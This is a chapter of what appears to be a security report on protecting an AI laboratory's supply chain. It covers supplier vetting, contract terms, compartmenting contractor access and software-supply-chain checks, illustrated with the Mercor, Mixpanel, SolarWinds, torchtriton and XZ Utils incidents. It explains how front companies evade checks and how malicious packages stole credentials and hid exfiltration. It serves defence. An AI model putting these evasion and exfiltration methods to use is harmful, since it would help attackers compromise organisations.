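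The check begins with the supplier's share register. The laboratory looks up who owns each company on it, and repeats this until it reaches people, governments or widely held public companies. Voting power matters more than financial stake. Suppose a foreign state owns 60 percent of a holding company that has 40 percent of the supplier's shares, and all of another company that has 12 percent. The state's financial stake is only 36 percent (0.6 × 40 + 12), but it controls how both companies vote, so it has 52 percent of the votes and can choose the board. The laboratory should also ask about special shares that carry a veto.

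The next check is on lenders, who may have power over a supplier without owning any of it. A lender may be able to demand early repayment, block a sale or take over the shares if the supplier defaults. A customer that provides half the supplier's income has similar power. Neither will appear on a share register, so the laboratory has to ask for the main loan terms and a list of the largest customers.

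The laboratory then checks who appointed the supplier's directors and senior managers, what other posts they hold, and whether they have worked for a foreign government or its companies. A state-owned investor that appointed a director and can dismiss them has a means of control over the supplier, but a director's foreign passport is not evidence of such control.

The locations of a supplier's staff can matter more than its registered address. A company in California may have its engineers, support desk and backups in three other countries. The laboratory should ask where the supplier and its subcontractors have staff who can log in to the laboratory's data, change the product's code or sign its updates.

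Finally, the laboratory asks which laws could force the supplier to help a state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Laboratories outside the United States also consider Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the American government compel communications providers to assist in surveillance. Which laws apply depends on where the supplier has staff, offices and data, as well as where it is registered.

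This work takes about three days for a supplier with a simple structure, and much longer if the structure includes companies in countries that keep company registers secret. It can reveal ties that the supplier has no reason to hide, but not a private agreement or pressure on an employee's family.

### How front companies get through

A front company is designed to pass such checks. An intelligence service can register it in a friendly country, list ordinary citizens as its shareholders and fund it through several other companies. The service can also buy a small firm with ten years of accounts and real customers, or a respected manufacturer, as happened with Crypto AG. A search of public registers then shows only what the front's owners filed.

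A rough calculation shows that passing the checks is weak evidence that a bidder is honest. Suppose one bidder in 200 is a front, and the checks catch 30 percent of fronts but also wrongly flag 5 percent of honest firms. About one in 270 of the bidders who pass is still a front. Only about 3 percent of those who fail are fronts, so most of the firms the laboratory turns away have done nothing wrong.

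The laboratory should also check whether the supplier makes sense as a business. A front company may charge less than its costs, have had few customers before it approached the laboratory, or show more interest in access than in payment. The laboratory can ask former customers about the firm, but it should find them itself and not rely on the supplier's list. Seeking out a supplier is also safer than accepting one that approached the laboratory, because an attacker cannot easily predict which firm the laboratory will pick.

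The attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows that suppliers without hostile owners can also be a risk. The attackers used front companies, according to press reports, but they also used real suppliers. In 2014, researchers at the security company Kaspersky traced the earliest known Stuxnet infections to five Iranian companies, most of them in industrial automation. The attackers apparently expected the infection to spread from these companies to the plant. The companies were victims, and a search of their shareholders and lenders would have found nothing. Checks on their computer security might have helped, but a small engineering company had little chance of keeping out a state.

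### Technical tests and site visits

The laboratory can learn more by examining the product. If the software will run on the laboratory's machines, engineers can install it on an isolated network, record every outside address it tries to contact and compare the permissions it requests with the ones it needs. They can also feed it malformed input to provoke crashes (fuzz testing) and hire penetration testers to attack it. The NIST control on assessments, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft, calls for such work before a product is selected, accepted, modified or updated.

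For the example laboratory, this takes about three weeks of an engineer's time per supplier, plus the testers' fees. Testing finds ordinary flaws and careless design in the version tested. A hidden function that starts only on a certain date, or at a signal from outside, will probably stay inactive during those three weeks. The next update may also add unexamined code. With an online service, the laboratory needs the supplier's permission to test and can test the system only from the outside, so it often has to rely on a summary of the supplier's own penetration test.

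A site visit takes about six person-days if three people go for two days each. It shows whether the company and its staff exist, who can walk into the server room, and whether practice matches the paperwork. Visitors learn most by asking for something unrehearsed. For example, they can ask an administrator to pull up the list of people with access to customer data and explain each name, or to restore a backup while they watch. If a labelling firm claims 120 staff but has desks for 15, visitors can ask where the others work. For a supplier whose main risk is its people, a visit may be worthwhile even at criticality 2.

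But the supplier knows about the visit in advance and can prepare for it. A visit also has little value when most staff work from home.

### Making the decision

Someone who does not need the product should make the final decision, because a team with a deadline tends to excuse gaps in the evidence. That person can accept the supplier, refuse it, or accept it with less access than it asked for.

For suppliers at the top levels, the right answer will often be to reduce their access. The example laboratory wants its code-hosting service to withstand an OC4 attacker. A good SOC 2 report, clean ownership and a successful penetration test would make the service a sensible choice for ordinary code, but they are not evidence that it can withstand an attacker at that level. The laboratory should therefore move the training methods code to a system it runs itself. It could keep the outside log-in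 service for general office work and give each compartment its own log-in system.

The written decision should list the open questions, the restrictions and the date of the next review. Any exception to the laboratory's rules should expire automatically, because a temporary permission granted in a busy week can otherwise last for years.

### Contract terms that matter

A contract can give the laboratory rights that it will not be able to negotiate after something has gone wrong, though the contract cannot make a supplier secure.

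| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Flow-down: the supplier's own suppliers must meet the same security requirements | Prevents a subcontractor from becoming the easy way in |
| Audit rights over records, systems and premises | Let the laboratory check the supplier's answers after signing |
| A list of everyone who will work on the laboratory's systems, with approval for additions | Stops strangers from replacing the people the laboratory agreed to |
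| A list of permitted countries and buildings | Keeps work and data from moving to places that the ownership check did not cover |
| Notice of a suspected breach within a fixed time, such as 24 hours | Lets the laboratory cut off access before an attacker uses it |
| Notice of a new owner, major lender or subcontractor | Gives time for a fresh review |
| Deletion of data during the contract as well as at its end | Reduces what a later breach can expose |
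| Exit: the right to suspend the service at once and to get help with moving | Frees the laboratory from a supplier it no longer trusts |

The NIST control on acquisition adds other useful items, such as acceptance criteria and a statement of who is responsible for each part of security. Contracts for accelerators also list the security features the chips must have.

Flow-down terms are less likely to reach firms further down the chain. If each firm has an 80 percent chance of passing the terms on properly, the terms have a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of reaching the third firm down. The laboratory can reduce this risk by requiring its direct supplier to get approval before subcontracting the laboratory's work, and to provide a copy of the signed terms.

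Notice periods can add up in the same way. If each of three firms in a chain has 72 hours to tell the next, news of a breach may take nine days to reach the laboratory without anyone breaking the contract, so the contract should require subcontractors to inform the laboratory directly. The notice period should also start when the supplier suspects a breach, because a supplier that must report only "confirmed" breaches can investigate for weeks before the period begins.

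Compensation is no substitute for these rights, because many suppliers limit their liability to a year's fees. The example laboratory pays $100,000 a year for its log-in service. If an intruder used that service to steal training methods worth $100 million, the laboratory could recover at most 0.1% of its loss under such a limit.

A small customer may not get these terms from a large supplier. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers of AI hardware have less bargaining power because so few firms make it, and large cloud providers tend to offer audit reports instead of inspections. A laboratory in this position should decide which terms are essential. For a supplier that can read sensitive work, notice of breaches and new subcontractors is probably more useful than the right to inspect the premises. If the supplier won't agree to give that notice, the laboratory can encrypt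 its data before handing it over, or keep the work in-house.

### Keeping watch after signing

Suppliers will change after they are vetted, so Thiergart and colleagues recommend continuously assessing every supplier against the same criteria. Software can do part of this cheaply by monitoring company registers, breach reports and certificate expiry dates. The example laboratory might add a full review every year for suppliers at criticality 3 and every two years for those at criticality 2.

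The laboratory should review a supplier again immediately after certain events. The clearest is a change of owner, which can invalidate the earlier ownership check. Others are a new lender or subcontractor, staff moving to another country, a breach, or a sudden change of auditor. A new feature can also introduce a supplier the laboratory never vetted, for example if the chat service adds an AI assistant that reads every channel and sends the text to another company. The laboratory can suspend the supplier's most sensitive access during the review.

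Ending a supplier's access quickly is difficult because the supplier may have user accounts, API keys, network connections and building passes, each controlled by a different team. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require organisations to promptly remove departing contractors' digital and physical access, recover their devices and confirm that no data remains in their personal accounts. At ISL3, they also require administrator rights to expire automatically.

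The attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management entered with a subcontractor's genuine credential, which the system accepted. Automatic expiry limits how long a stolen credential works. If it is stolen at a random point in its life, a credential that lasts a year will on average work for another six months, and one that lasts eight hours will work for another four hours. An attacker who still controls the subcontractor's computer can steal the next credential too, so the laboratory also has to watch for unusual behaviour, such as a support account that opens files at night or downloads far more than the job needs. A second log-in factor, such as a physical security key, makes a stolen password much less useful.

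A laboratory can test its arrangements by choosing a supplier and timing how long it takes to cut off all of the supplier's access to its systems. On the first attempt, the laboratory will often find an account missing from the inventory.

### How OpenAI handled the Mixpanel breach

OpenAI went through most of these steps in November 2025. It used Mixpanel, a data analytics firm, to study how customers used the website for its programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their software to OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that hackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems and exported a file of customer data.

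According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the intruder on 9 November (SiliconANGLE gives the date as 8 November), told OpenAI that it was investigating, and handed over the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI could not see exactly whose data was in the file until 16 days after the discovery, and it published its notice the next day. A contract can shorten this delay by requiring the supplier to give notice of the breach and to hand over affected data as soon as it has identified it.

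The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. On the scale for ranking suppliers, Mixpanel would score 1 for what it could read, since this was ordinary business information. An attacker can still use it to write a convincing message to a developer by name, and OpenAI warned customers to expect such messages. Studying how people use a website does not normally require their names or email addresses, and the thieves would have got much less if Mixpanel had received only random identifiers.

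OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services during the investigation, examined the data, notified the people affected and then stopped using the firm. It could act quickly partly because its service could run without an analytics tool. A laboratory whose log-in service suffered a breach could not switch it off as easily, so exit plans matter most for the suppliers that are hardest to replace. Dropping Mixpanel could not recover the stolen file, and only sending less data or having it deleted earlier would have reduced the loss.

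The breach also led OpenAI to extend its security reviews to its other suppliers and to raise its requirements for all of them. On 19 December it corrected its public notice, which had mentioned only API users. The file also covered some ChatGPT users who had sent help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website. OpenAI had notified them along with the other affected users, so only the public notice was wrong.

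## Limiting what each contractor can see

Vetting makes breaches at contractors less likely, but some will still happen. The damage depends on how much of the laboratory's work the breached contractor holds. Few contractors need the model weights, but those who label data, write training code or run servers need to know something about the laboratory's methods to do their work. The laboratory therefore tries to divide the work so that no contractor holds enough to reconstruct a method.

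### Four levels of separation

On RAND's scale for insights, this division begins at ISL2 and gets stricter at each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher who helps choose the training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher saves it on her laptop. An attacker can then get the recipe by breaking into any one of those employees' accounts.

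At ISL2 the company shares sensitive research only with people who need it. The researcher asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends a summary of how the results vary with the data, but keeps the training recipe within the team. This costs almost nothing, but it depends on managers' judgement, and a manager in a hurry may send the whole document.

ISL3 turns the habit into a formal system. Each compartment has a codeword that doesn't reveal its subject (ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for the data team), a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. The log-in system enforces the list. For example, someone authorised for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel that logs every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because this is the first transfer between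 the two compartments. An insider who collects small pieces of information from many compartments would leave a trail of such transfers.

At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who fully controls SUMMIT's servers still can't open ALPINE's files. Two authorised people must approve the transfer. Each recipient's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies that copy if it leaks. The operating system also tracks any document the researcher bases on the summary and restricts where she can send it.

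ISL5 separates people and buildings. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them goes through a review and a cooling-off period. For example, a researcher who requests information from the ALPINE compartment does not know who works there. Her request goes to administrative staff who handle the paperwork but are not allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write a summary, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

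Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they write that an attacker who took over all of SUMMIT's systems at the top two levels would learn nothing about ALPINE. The attacker would still get the summaries, and enough of them might describe the recipe. The scenarios are also untested illustrations. Shared tools can undo the separation too. The same researchers warn that an internal AI assistant with access to most of the company's code may reveal one compartment's work to people outside it. An assistant for contractors should therefore be able to open only the files that those contractors can open themselves.

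### What a labelling firm needs to know

Suppose the example laboratory's training methods team has found that a model learns mathematics faster when people mark the first wrong step in each solution, and when the current model solves each problem about half the time. The labelling firm's project manager asks what the labels are for. This is a reasonable question, because the answer would help in training the labellers.

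The firm must not see anything from the training methods compartment, so the training methods team sends the data selection team a short specification through the logged channel, and the data selection team writes the task sheet.

| Information | Do labellers need it? | What the firm receives |
|---|---|---|
| What to mark | Yes | An instruction to mark the first step that does not follow from the earlier ones |
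| Worked examples | Yes | Examples written for the task sheet, with none from real experiments |
| Difficult cases | Yes | Rules for skipped steps, and for wrong steps that lead to the right answer |
| Required expertise | Yes | A degree in mathematics |
| Purpose | In part | A statement that the task checks mathematical reasoning |
| How the team chose the problems | No | The problems in random order |
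| Which model wrote the solutions | No | Files without model names or version numbers |
| Whether earlier labels improved the model | No | Feedback on the labellers' accuracy only |
| Size of the whole project | No | The size of the current batch |

Anyone who reads the sheet can still tell from the task that the laboratory is interested in individual steps of reasoning, however the sheet is worded. If the laboratory needs to keep that interest secret, its own staff have to do the labelling.

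The firm could also work out how the team chose the problems, because about half of the solutions it receives will be correct. The laboratory can disguise this by adding easier problems and discarding their labels. If half of a batch of 10,000 solutions are correct, adding 8,000 more, 95 percent of them correct, raises the share to 70 percent, but the laboratory then pays for 80 percent more labelling. It should also send only one solution to each problem, since several would reveal the model's success rate on that problem. The disguise is hardly worth the money, because rivals will probably discover the selection method within months.

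The solutions are themselves sensitive if an unreleased model wrote them. Thiergart and colleagues count the outputs of the most capable models among the assets to protect, because a thief can use those outputs to train an imitation or study how the original model works. The laboratory can send solutions from an older model instead if the labels would be just as useful.

Similar limits work for programmers. The training-code consultancy can speed up one module with a copy of that module, a description of its inputs and outputs, and invented test data. It does not need the rest of the code or the results of real training runs.

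Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can reveal a method as they accumulate. Once or twice a year, the laboratory can collect everything it has sent to one contractor, give it to an engineer from outside the compartment along with the published research, and ask the engineer to work out the method. If the engineer succeeds within a few days, a competitor with the same files probably could too.

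At ISL4, the laboratory can give each labelling team slightly different worked examples, so that it can trace a leaked sheet to the team that had it. Most labelling firms cannot meet ISL5, because it forbids remote work on protected insights and thousands of freelancers cannot move into a secure building. A laboratory at that level must use its own staff for the sensitive labelling.

### The Mercor breach

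The breach at Mercor in March 2026 showed the risk of several laboratories giving sensitive work to the same contractor. Mercor's experts include doctors, lawyers and engineers, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Before reaching Mercor, the attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, used credentials stolen through the compromised scanner, Trivy, to publish the malicious LiteLLM versions of 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

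LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public repository that distributed the package, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. It took 1 hour 19 minutes for the first user to report a problem, and most of the remaining time for PyPI to block the files. PyPI's figure is probably the better one, because PyPI received the upload and blocked it. LiteLLM itself told users to check anything they had installed over a period of more than five hours.

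People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of affected organisations is unknown but must be much lower, because one company's build system may download a package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations fetched whichever version was newest. Users who had fixed the version in advance (version pinning) did not receive the malicious code.

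Mercor confirmed the attack to its staff on 31 March. It told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but did not answer questions about what the thieves had taken (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The detailed descriptions of the stolen data come from the attackers and court filings. A group using the name Lapsus$ said it had about four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives the alleged asking price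 as $1 million, which is less than Mercor pays its experts in a day.

The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor had not validated it. The attackers' name, Lapsus$, is also doubtful. In WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), the security analyst Allan Liska finds nothing in the group's posts to connect it with the original Lapsus$, which reached Okta in 2022.

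Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation on 25 June. It said the breach exposed sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It also said the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers run the work on their own platforms. Mercor has an interest in understating the loss, while people selling stolen data have reason to exaggerate it. The company did not say how many people were affected or what customer information was exposed, so outsiders still can't tell whether the thieves got any laboratory's methods.

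The customers reacted differently. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and experts on its projects could no longer log paid hours. A company spokesman confirmed the pause, according to a news article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was not affected. Anthropic declined to comment.

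Mercor said in its June statement that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Two weeks later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in its headline that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both claims can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

### What would have reduced the loss

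If Mercor's account is right, the most useful division was the one some customers had already made by having experts log in to a labelling platform run by the laboratory. The task sheets, model outputs and finished labels then stay on the laboratory's machines, so a thief who copies the contractor's database gets names, payments and messages but not the labelling work. The platform needs to be separate from the laboratory's other systems, or each labeller's account becomes a way into them.

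Separate credentials for each customer would also have helped, because the malicious code collected keys and the damage depended on what each key could open. A contractor that stores every customer's files behind one cloud account can lose them all if one key is stolen. A thief gets access to fewer projects if each project has its own account and encryption key, and if the machines that install open-source packages hold only the keys they need.

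Deleting data promptly, one of the contract terms described earlier, can greatly reduce how much a breach exposes. A firm that deletes each batch 30 days after delivery holds about one twenty-fourth as much data as one that keeps everything for two years. Mercor also had reason to hold its experts' identity documents, but project teams do not need them, so they can be kept in a separate system that few employees can open.

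Mercor and its competitors use codenames for projects, but this did little to conceal a Meta project called Chordus. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* names the project, connects it with Meta and describes its purpose, which was to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources. A codename protects a project only if the messages and files that use it leave out the customer's name and the project's purpose.

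Showing each labeller only a few tasks would not have helped much either. It limits what one dishonest labeller can take, but the firm's central systems still hold every task. The laboratory has to divide the work between firms, or keep part of it in-house, to protect against the theft of a firm's whole database.

### Contractors that also work for rivals

A contractor with several competing customers can pass information between them without anyone stealing it. Its project managers learn what one laboratory considers good training data and may unintentionally use that knowledge when working for another. Freelance experts often work for more than one labelling firm. A lawsuit against Mercor, described by the BHRRC, alleges that the firm trained customers' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor disputes the claims.

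Customers may leave a contractor that can see their research priorities if a competitor buys a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the largest data-labelling firms, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with the firm, though it had expected to spend about $200 million there that year. OpenAI, which had already been reducing its use of Scale, wound down its remaining work with the firm. Customers feared that Meta could learn their research priorities from the data they ordered. Scale said it remained independent and would protect their data.

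Meta's shares carried no votes, so the check on voting power described earlier would not have flagged Meta as controlling Scale. The customers sensibly looked at people and incentives instead, since Meta, their competitor, now owned nearly half of Scale and employed its founder. They did not need proof that Scale had leaked anything before leaving. But leaving could not recover the task sheets Scale already held or erase what its managers had learned from them.

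Business Insider found that Scale AI kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. A laboratory that shares a contractor with its rivals should ask for a project team that doesn't work for competitors, a cooling-off period before team members move to a competitor's project, and a separate workspace that outsiders can't open. It should also test the workspace by trying to open a link to it from a private computer.

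These terms are hard to enforce with freelancers, who depend on taking work from several firms. It is more reliable to assume that a rival will eventually see the task sheet and to leave out anything the laboratory could not accept losing.

### Cloud staff and digital escorts

A cloud provider's engineers sometimes need access to a customer's systems to fix a fault. The provider can have a trusted employee supervise them, but this protects the customer only if the supervisor understands the work.

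In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers could not have direct access, so they described each fix to a "digital escort", an American citizen with a security clearance, who entered the commands. Many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and one said that they could not tell whether the commands were malicious. Microsoft said that the escorts had training and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests.

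ProPublica described a weakness in the arrangement but did not report an attack that exploited it. Microsoft said within days that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. The change removed one group of engineers, but an escort who can't understand a command is no better at stopping a bribed engineer in another country.

A laboratory can ask its cloud provider to request access each time it needs to fix a specific fault. The laboratory then grants access for a few hours, and an engineer with the relevant skills reads each command before it runs. The laboratory keeps its own copy of the log. It can also encrypt stored files with keys that the provider does not hold, but ordinary servers must decrypt data to compute with it, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read it then.

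Escorting the data centre operator's staff protects the servers only if the escort can tell when a technician is plugging in the wrong device.

### Screening contract workers

Some contract workers need real access, and the laboratory has to decide how closely to check them. Thiergart and colleagues sort people into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 requires baseline background checks. SenL-4 and SenL-5 add interviews with the person and with people who know them, and the checkers verify the answers. Monitoring and obligations also become stricter at higher levels. Monitoring goes from periodic checks to close observation of how people use compartmented systems, and obligations go from an ordinary non-disclosure agreement to restrictions that continue after the person leaves.

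Anyone not at SenL-5 needs an escort to enter areas where staff store or process protected information. People at SenL-5 may enter without one, but two authorised people must still be present. The same rule would apply to contract cleaners and repair technicians, so the laboratory must either screen them as thoroughly as its most trusted researchers or escort them on every visit.

Upper-level screening is practical only for small groups. If interviews and checks take ten hours per person, screening 3,000 labellers would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of work for one person. Screening 30 would take 300 hours. Dividing the work first keeps the group that needs this screening small, because most labellers then see nothing that requires more than baseline checks.

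American law also limits what a private company can do:

- An employer that buys a background report must get the person's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it.
- Most private employers cannot require a lie-detector test.
- Discrimination law restricts hiring by citizenship or national origin unless a law or government contract requires it.
- California, where many laboratories are based, makes most agreements not to work for a competitor void, although duties of confidentiality survive.

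European data protection law restricts how firms use criminal records and monitor staff, so a labelling firm with workers in several countries can't apply one procedure everywhere. The contractor usually does the screening, and the laboratory sees only a statement that each worker has passed. The laboratory can ask for a description of the checks and, with the workers' permission, inspect a sample of records. If it starts to select and direct individual workers, a court may treat it as their employer.

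These limits matter most at the highest security level, ISL5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict some insights to people cleared under a single country's system or an equivalent process, which may need a government's help. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the closest that private companies can get to government clearances, but leave open whether that is close enough.

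### Contracts hidden from ordinary inspectors

Governments have long hidden sensitive work from most of their own cleared staff. In the United States, a few senior officials can set up a special access programme when they judge that ordinary classification does not protect something well enough. Even someone with a top-secret clearance can see the programme's information only if they are on its access list and have shown that they need the information for their work.

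Some programmes also hide their suppliers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency normally inspects the security of companies with classified contracts. Under a "carve-out" contract, the Department of Defense relieves the agency of some or all of that duty, and security officers with access to the programme inspect the company instead. The department acknowledges that some programmes exist and denies or conceals that others do. It reports on these programmes to Congress, but it may inform only the senior members of certain committees about the most closely held ones.

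A laboratory can copy part of this. It can extend the code names in its supplier inventory to purchasing and have an authorised buyer inside the compartment handle the contract. This is more useful when each compartment buys separately. The laboratory should also copy the substitute inspection, because otherwise a manager could use secrecy to protect a bad supplier from review. If the usual auditors may not see a contract, someone else must have the time and authority to examine it, and that person should not report to the head of the compartment. A private company has no equivalent of a congressional committee, but it can give one board member or outside auditor a full list of its hidden contracts.

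### What separation costs

Labellers who don't know the purpose of a task make more mistakes, because they have to guess when the instructions don't cover a case. If the error rate rises from 4 to 7 percent, a set of 100,000 labels has 3,000 more errors, some of which may harm the project more than a leaked task sheet would. An employee who knows the purpose can answer the labellers' questions each day without revealing it. The laboratory can also have its own staff label a small sample and compare the results.

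Compartments also slow research. If a project needs 15 answers in sequence from another compartment, and each takes two working days instead of a few minutes, the project takes six weeks longer. Two teams may also build the same tool because neither knows about the other's work. A shared collection of ordinary tools, open to every compartment and free of sensitive methods, prevents some of this duplication.

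The least visible drawback of limiting access is that fewer people can notice a problem. Suppose 40 people can examine a training dataset, and each has a 5 percent chance of spotting that someone has tampered with it. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 87 percent, but falls to 34 percent if the laboratory cuts the group to eight. If each person also has a 1 percent chance of leaking the method in a given year, the smaller group lowers the annual chance of a leak from 33 to 8 percent. Colleagues do not act independently, so the true figures would differ, but this trade-off is why a laboratory might use small groups to prevent theft and larger ones to detect sabotage.

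A reviewer who can look into several compartments would restore some of the lost scrutiny, but an attacker would gain more by recruiting that reviewer than by recruiting anyone else. RAND's ISL5 rules would not allow anyone to have that much access to the most sensitive compartments. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and changes of duty, so that a different person does the job for a while and may notice what the usual person has missed or hidden. Contractors also need a way to report concerns. A labeller who sees strange patterns in the data should be able to tell someone at the laboratory, even without knowing what the project is for.

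## Controlling outside software, models and data

Most measures for contractors depend on a contract. An open-source developer has no contract with the laboratory and may not know that it uses their code, so the laboratory has to check the code itself. It can do this at several points between the developer's computer and its own research cluster, the group of servers on which researchers train models.

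Suppose the example laboratory's training methods team wants to use Fastload, a fictional open-source package that reads training data quickly. One volunteer maintains it, and it depends on 30 other packages. Three real attacks illustrate what each check could catch.

| Attack | How the malicious code got in | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | A stranger gave a package on PyPI the same name as a PyTorch component | 5 days, 25 to 30 December 2022 | PyTorch's developers learned of the package on 30 December |
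| SolarWinds | Intruders in the company's build system swapped in a malicious file | Nearly 9 months, March to December 2020 | The security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network |
| XZ Utils | A trusted maintainer added it to a release | 34 days, 24 February to 29 March 2024 | An engineer at Microsoft, Andres Freund, looked into why log-ins were half a second slow |

PyTorch's developers kept the genuine torchtriton package on their own server, but pip, Python's usual installation program, gave priority to a false package of the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch, the false package copied log-in keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, each smaller than 99,999 bytes, which is easily enough for a two-page training recipe. It sent the files out disguised as internet address look-ups (DNS queries), which many firewalls allow. The cloud security company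 Wiz (2022) records that the uploader denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, but the victims cannot check this.

SolarWinds sells software for monitoring networks, and up to 18,000 customers installed the malicious updates. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. XZ Utils is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years and became a maintainer before releasing versions with a backdoor. Freund found the backdoor before it reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions.

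### Reviewing a package before anyone uses it

At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require the laboratory to review each outside package it uses for training, deployment or data handling, and to put approved packages on an allow-list. For Fastload, the reviewer would ask who can publish releases, whether that has changed recently, whether the package runs code while it installs, and whether it includes compiled files that nobody can read.

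The reviewer should also ask whether the laboratory needs the package. Thiergart and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in-house where the supply chain risk is unacceptable. If the team needs only 300 lines of Fastload, an engineer could probably replace them in a day, and the laboratory would have 31 fewer packages to watch.

An allow-list would have stopped the fake torchtriton package only if it gave each package's source as well as its name, because the fake had the same name as the real package but came from PyPI instead of PyTorch's server. Code review would probably have missed the XZ Utils backdoor. The attacker hid most of the code in compressed test files and put the script that activated it in the release archive but not in the public repository, where reviewers usually look.

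The reviewer should open Fastload on a separate machine that holds nothing sensitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that flaws in version-control systems, the programs that store and copy source code, may let a malicious repository run commands as soon as someone clones or unpacks it. On such a machine, torchtriton would have had no log-in keys or research files to steal. But the SolarWinds code would have passed a short test there, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers.

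### Pinning, waiting and checking signatures

After the review, the laboratory copies the approved version of Fastload and its 30 dependencies to an internal server and records the hash of every file. Researchers' machines install packages only from that server and reject any file with a different hash. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning all code dependencies to specific versions with verified hashes. This would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases and torchtriton, which reached people installing PyTorch's newest daily version. It would not have helped a laboratory that had approved a malicious version of XZ Utils, since every machine would have installed the same file with the correct hash.

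The laboratory then waits for a fixed period, say 14 days, before considering new versions of Fastload. This wait would have kept out torchtriton and the LiteLLM releases, which others discovered within days or hours. It would have failed against XZ Utils and SolarWinds. Even a 30-day wait would have let in the first bad version of XZ Utils four days before Freund's warning.

Waiting to install a new release works because other users install it at once and report problems, and because security companies scan it. Waiting gives little protection against code that activates only inside one laboratory, since nobody else will see the code do anything wrong.

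The laboratory also checks the author's digital signature on each new version. This check would have stopped the torchtriton attack if PyTorch had signed the genuine package and users' machines had required the signature. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks, because SolarWinds signed the malicious updates with its own certificate, as it did all its updates, and Jia Tan was entitled to sign XZ Utils releases.

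### Rebuilding from source

Reviewing source code does not reveal changes made while it is being compiled into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The SolarWinds intruders altered the product at this stage. The laboratory can look for such changes by compiling its own copy of Fastload from the source code and comparing the result with the binary that the author published.

The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler records the time or a folder name, or processes files in a different order. Developers can remove these differences by fixing the recorded date, sorting the files and specifying the exact version of every tool. After that, even a one-bit difference needs an explanation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues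 require reproducible builds for key software at ISL4.

Rebuilding the software from source would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, but only the company could have done this, because customers did not have the source code. SolarWinds later began to build its software in several separate environments and compare the results. A laboratory that rebuilt XZ Utils from the release archive would have missed the backdoor, because the archive contained the malicious script and every rebuild would have reproduced the backdoor. Rebuilding from the public repository would have produced a different binary.

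An organisation cannot rebuild software from source if the supplier releases it only as binaries. Chip makers release several of the libraries that run on their accelerators this way, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists such files among the places where compromised code may be hidden.

The last check limits what may run in the cluster. In their draft for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues keep the weights in isolated networks that run only tested and signed code, and they ban interactive coding there. Researchers and AI models can run unreviewed experiments elsewhere, in confined machines with few privileges. A cluster with no outside connection would have prevented the SolarWinds code from contacting its controllers, but it would not stop a package like Fastload from quietly corrupting the training data it reads.

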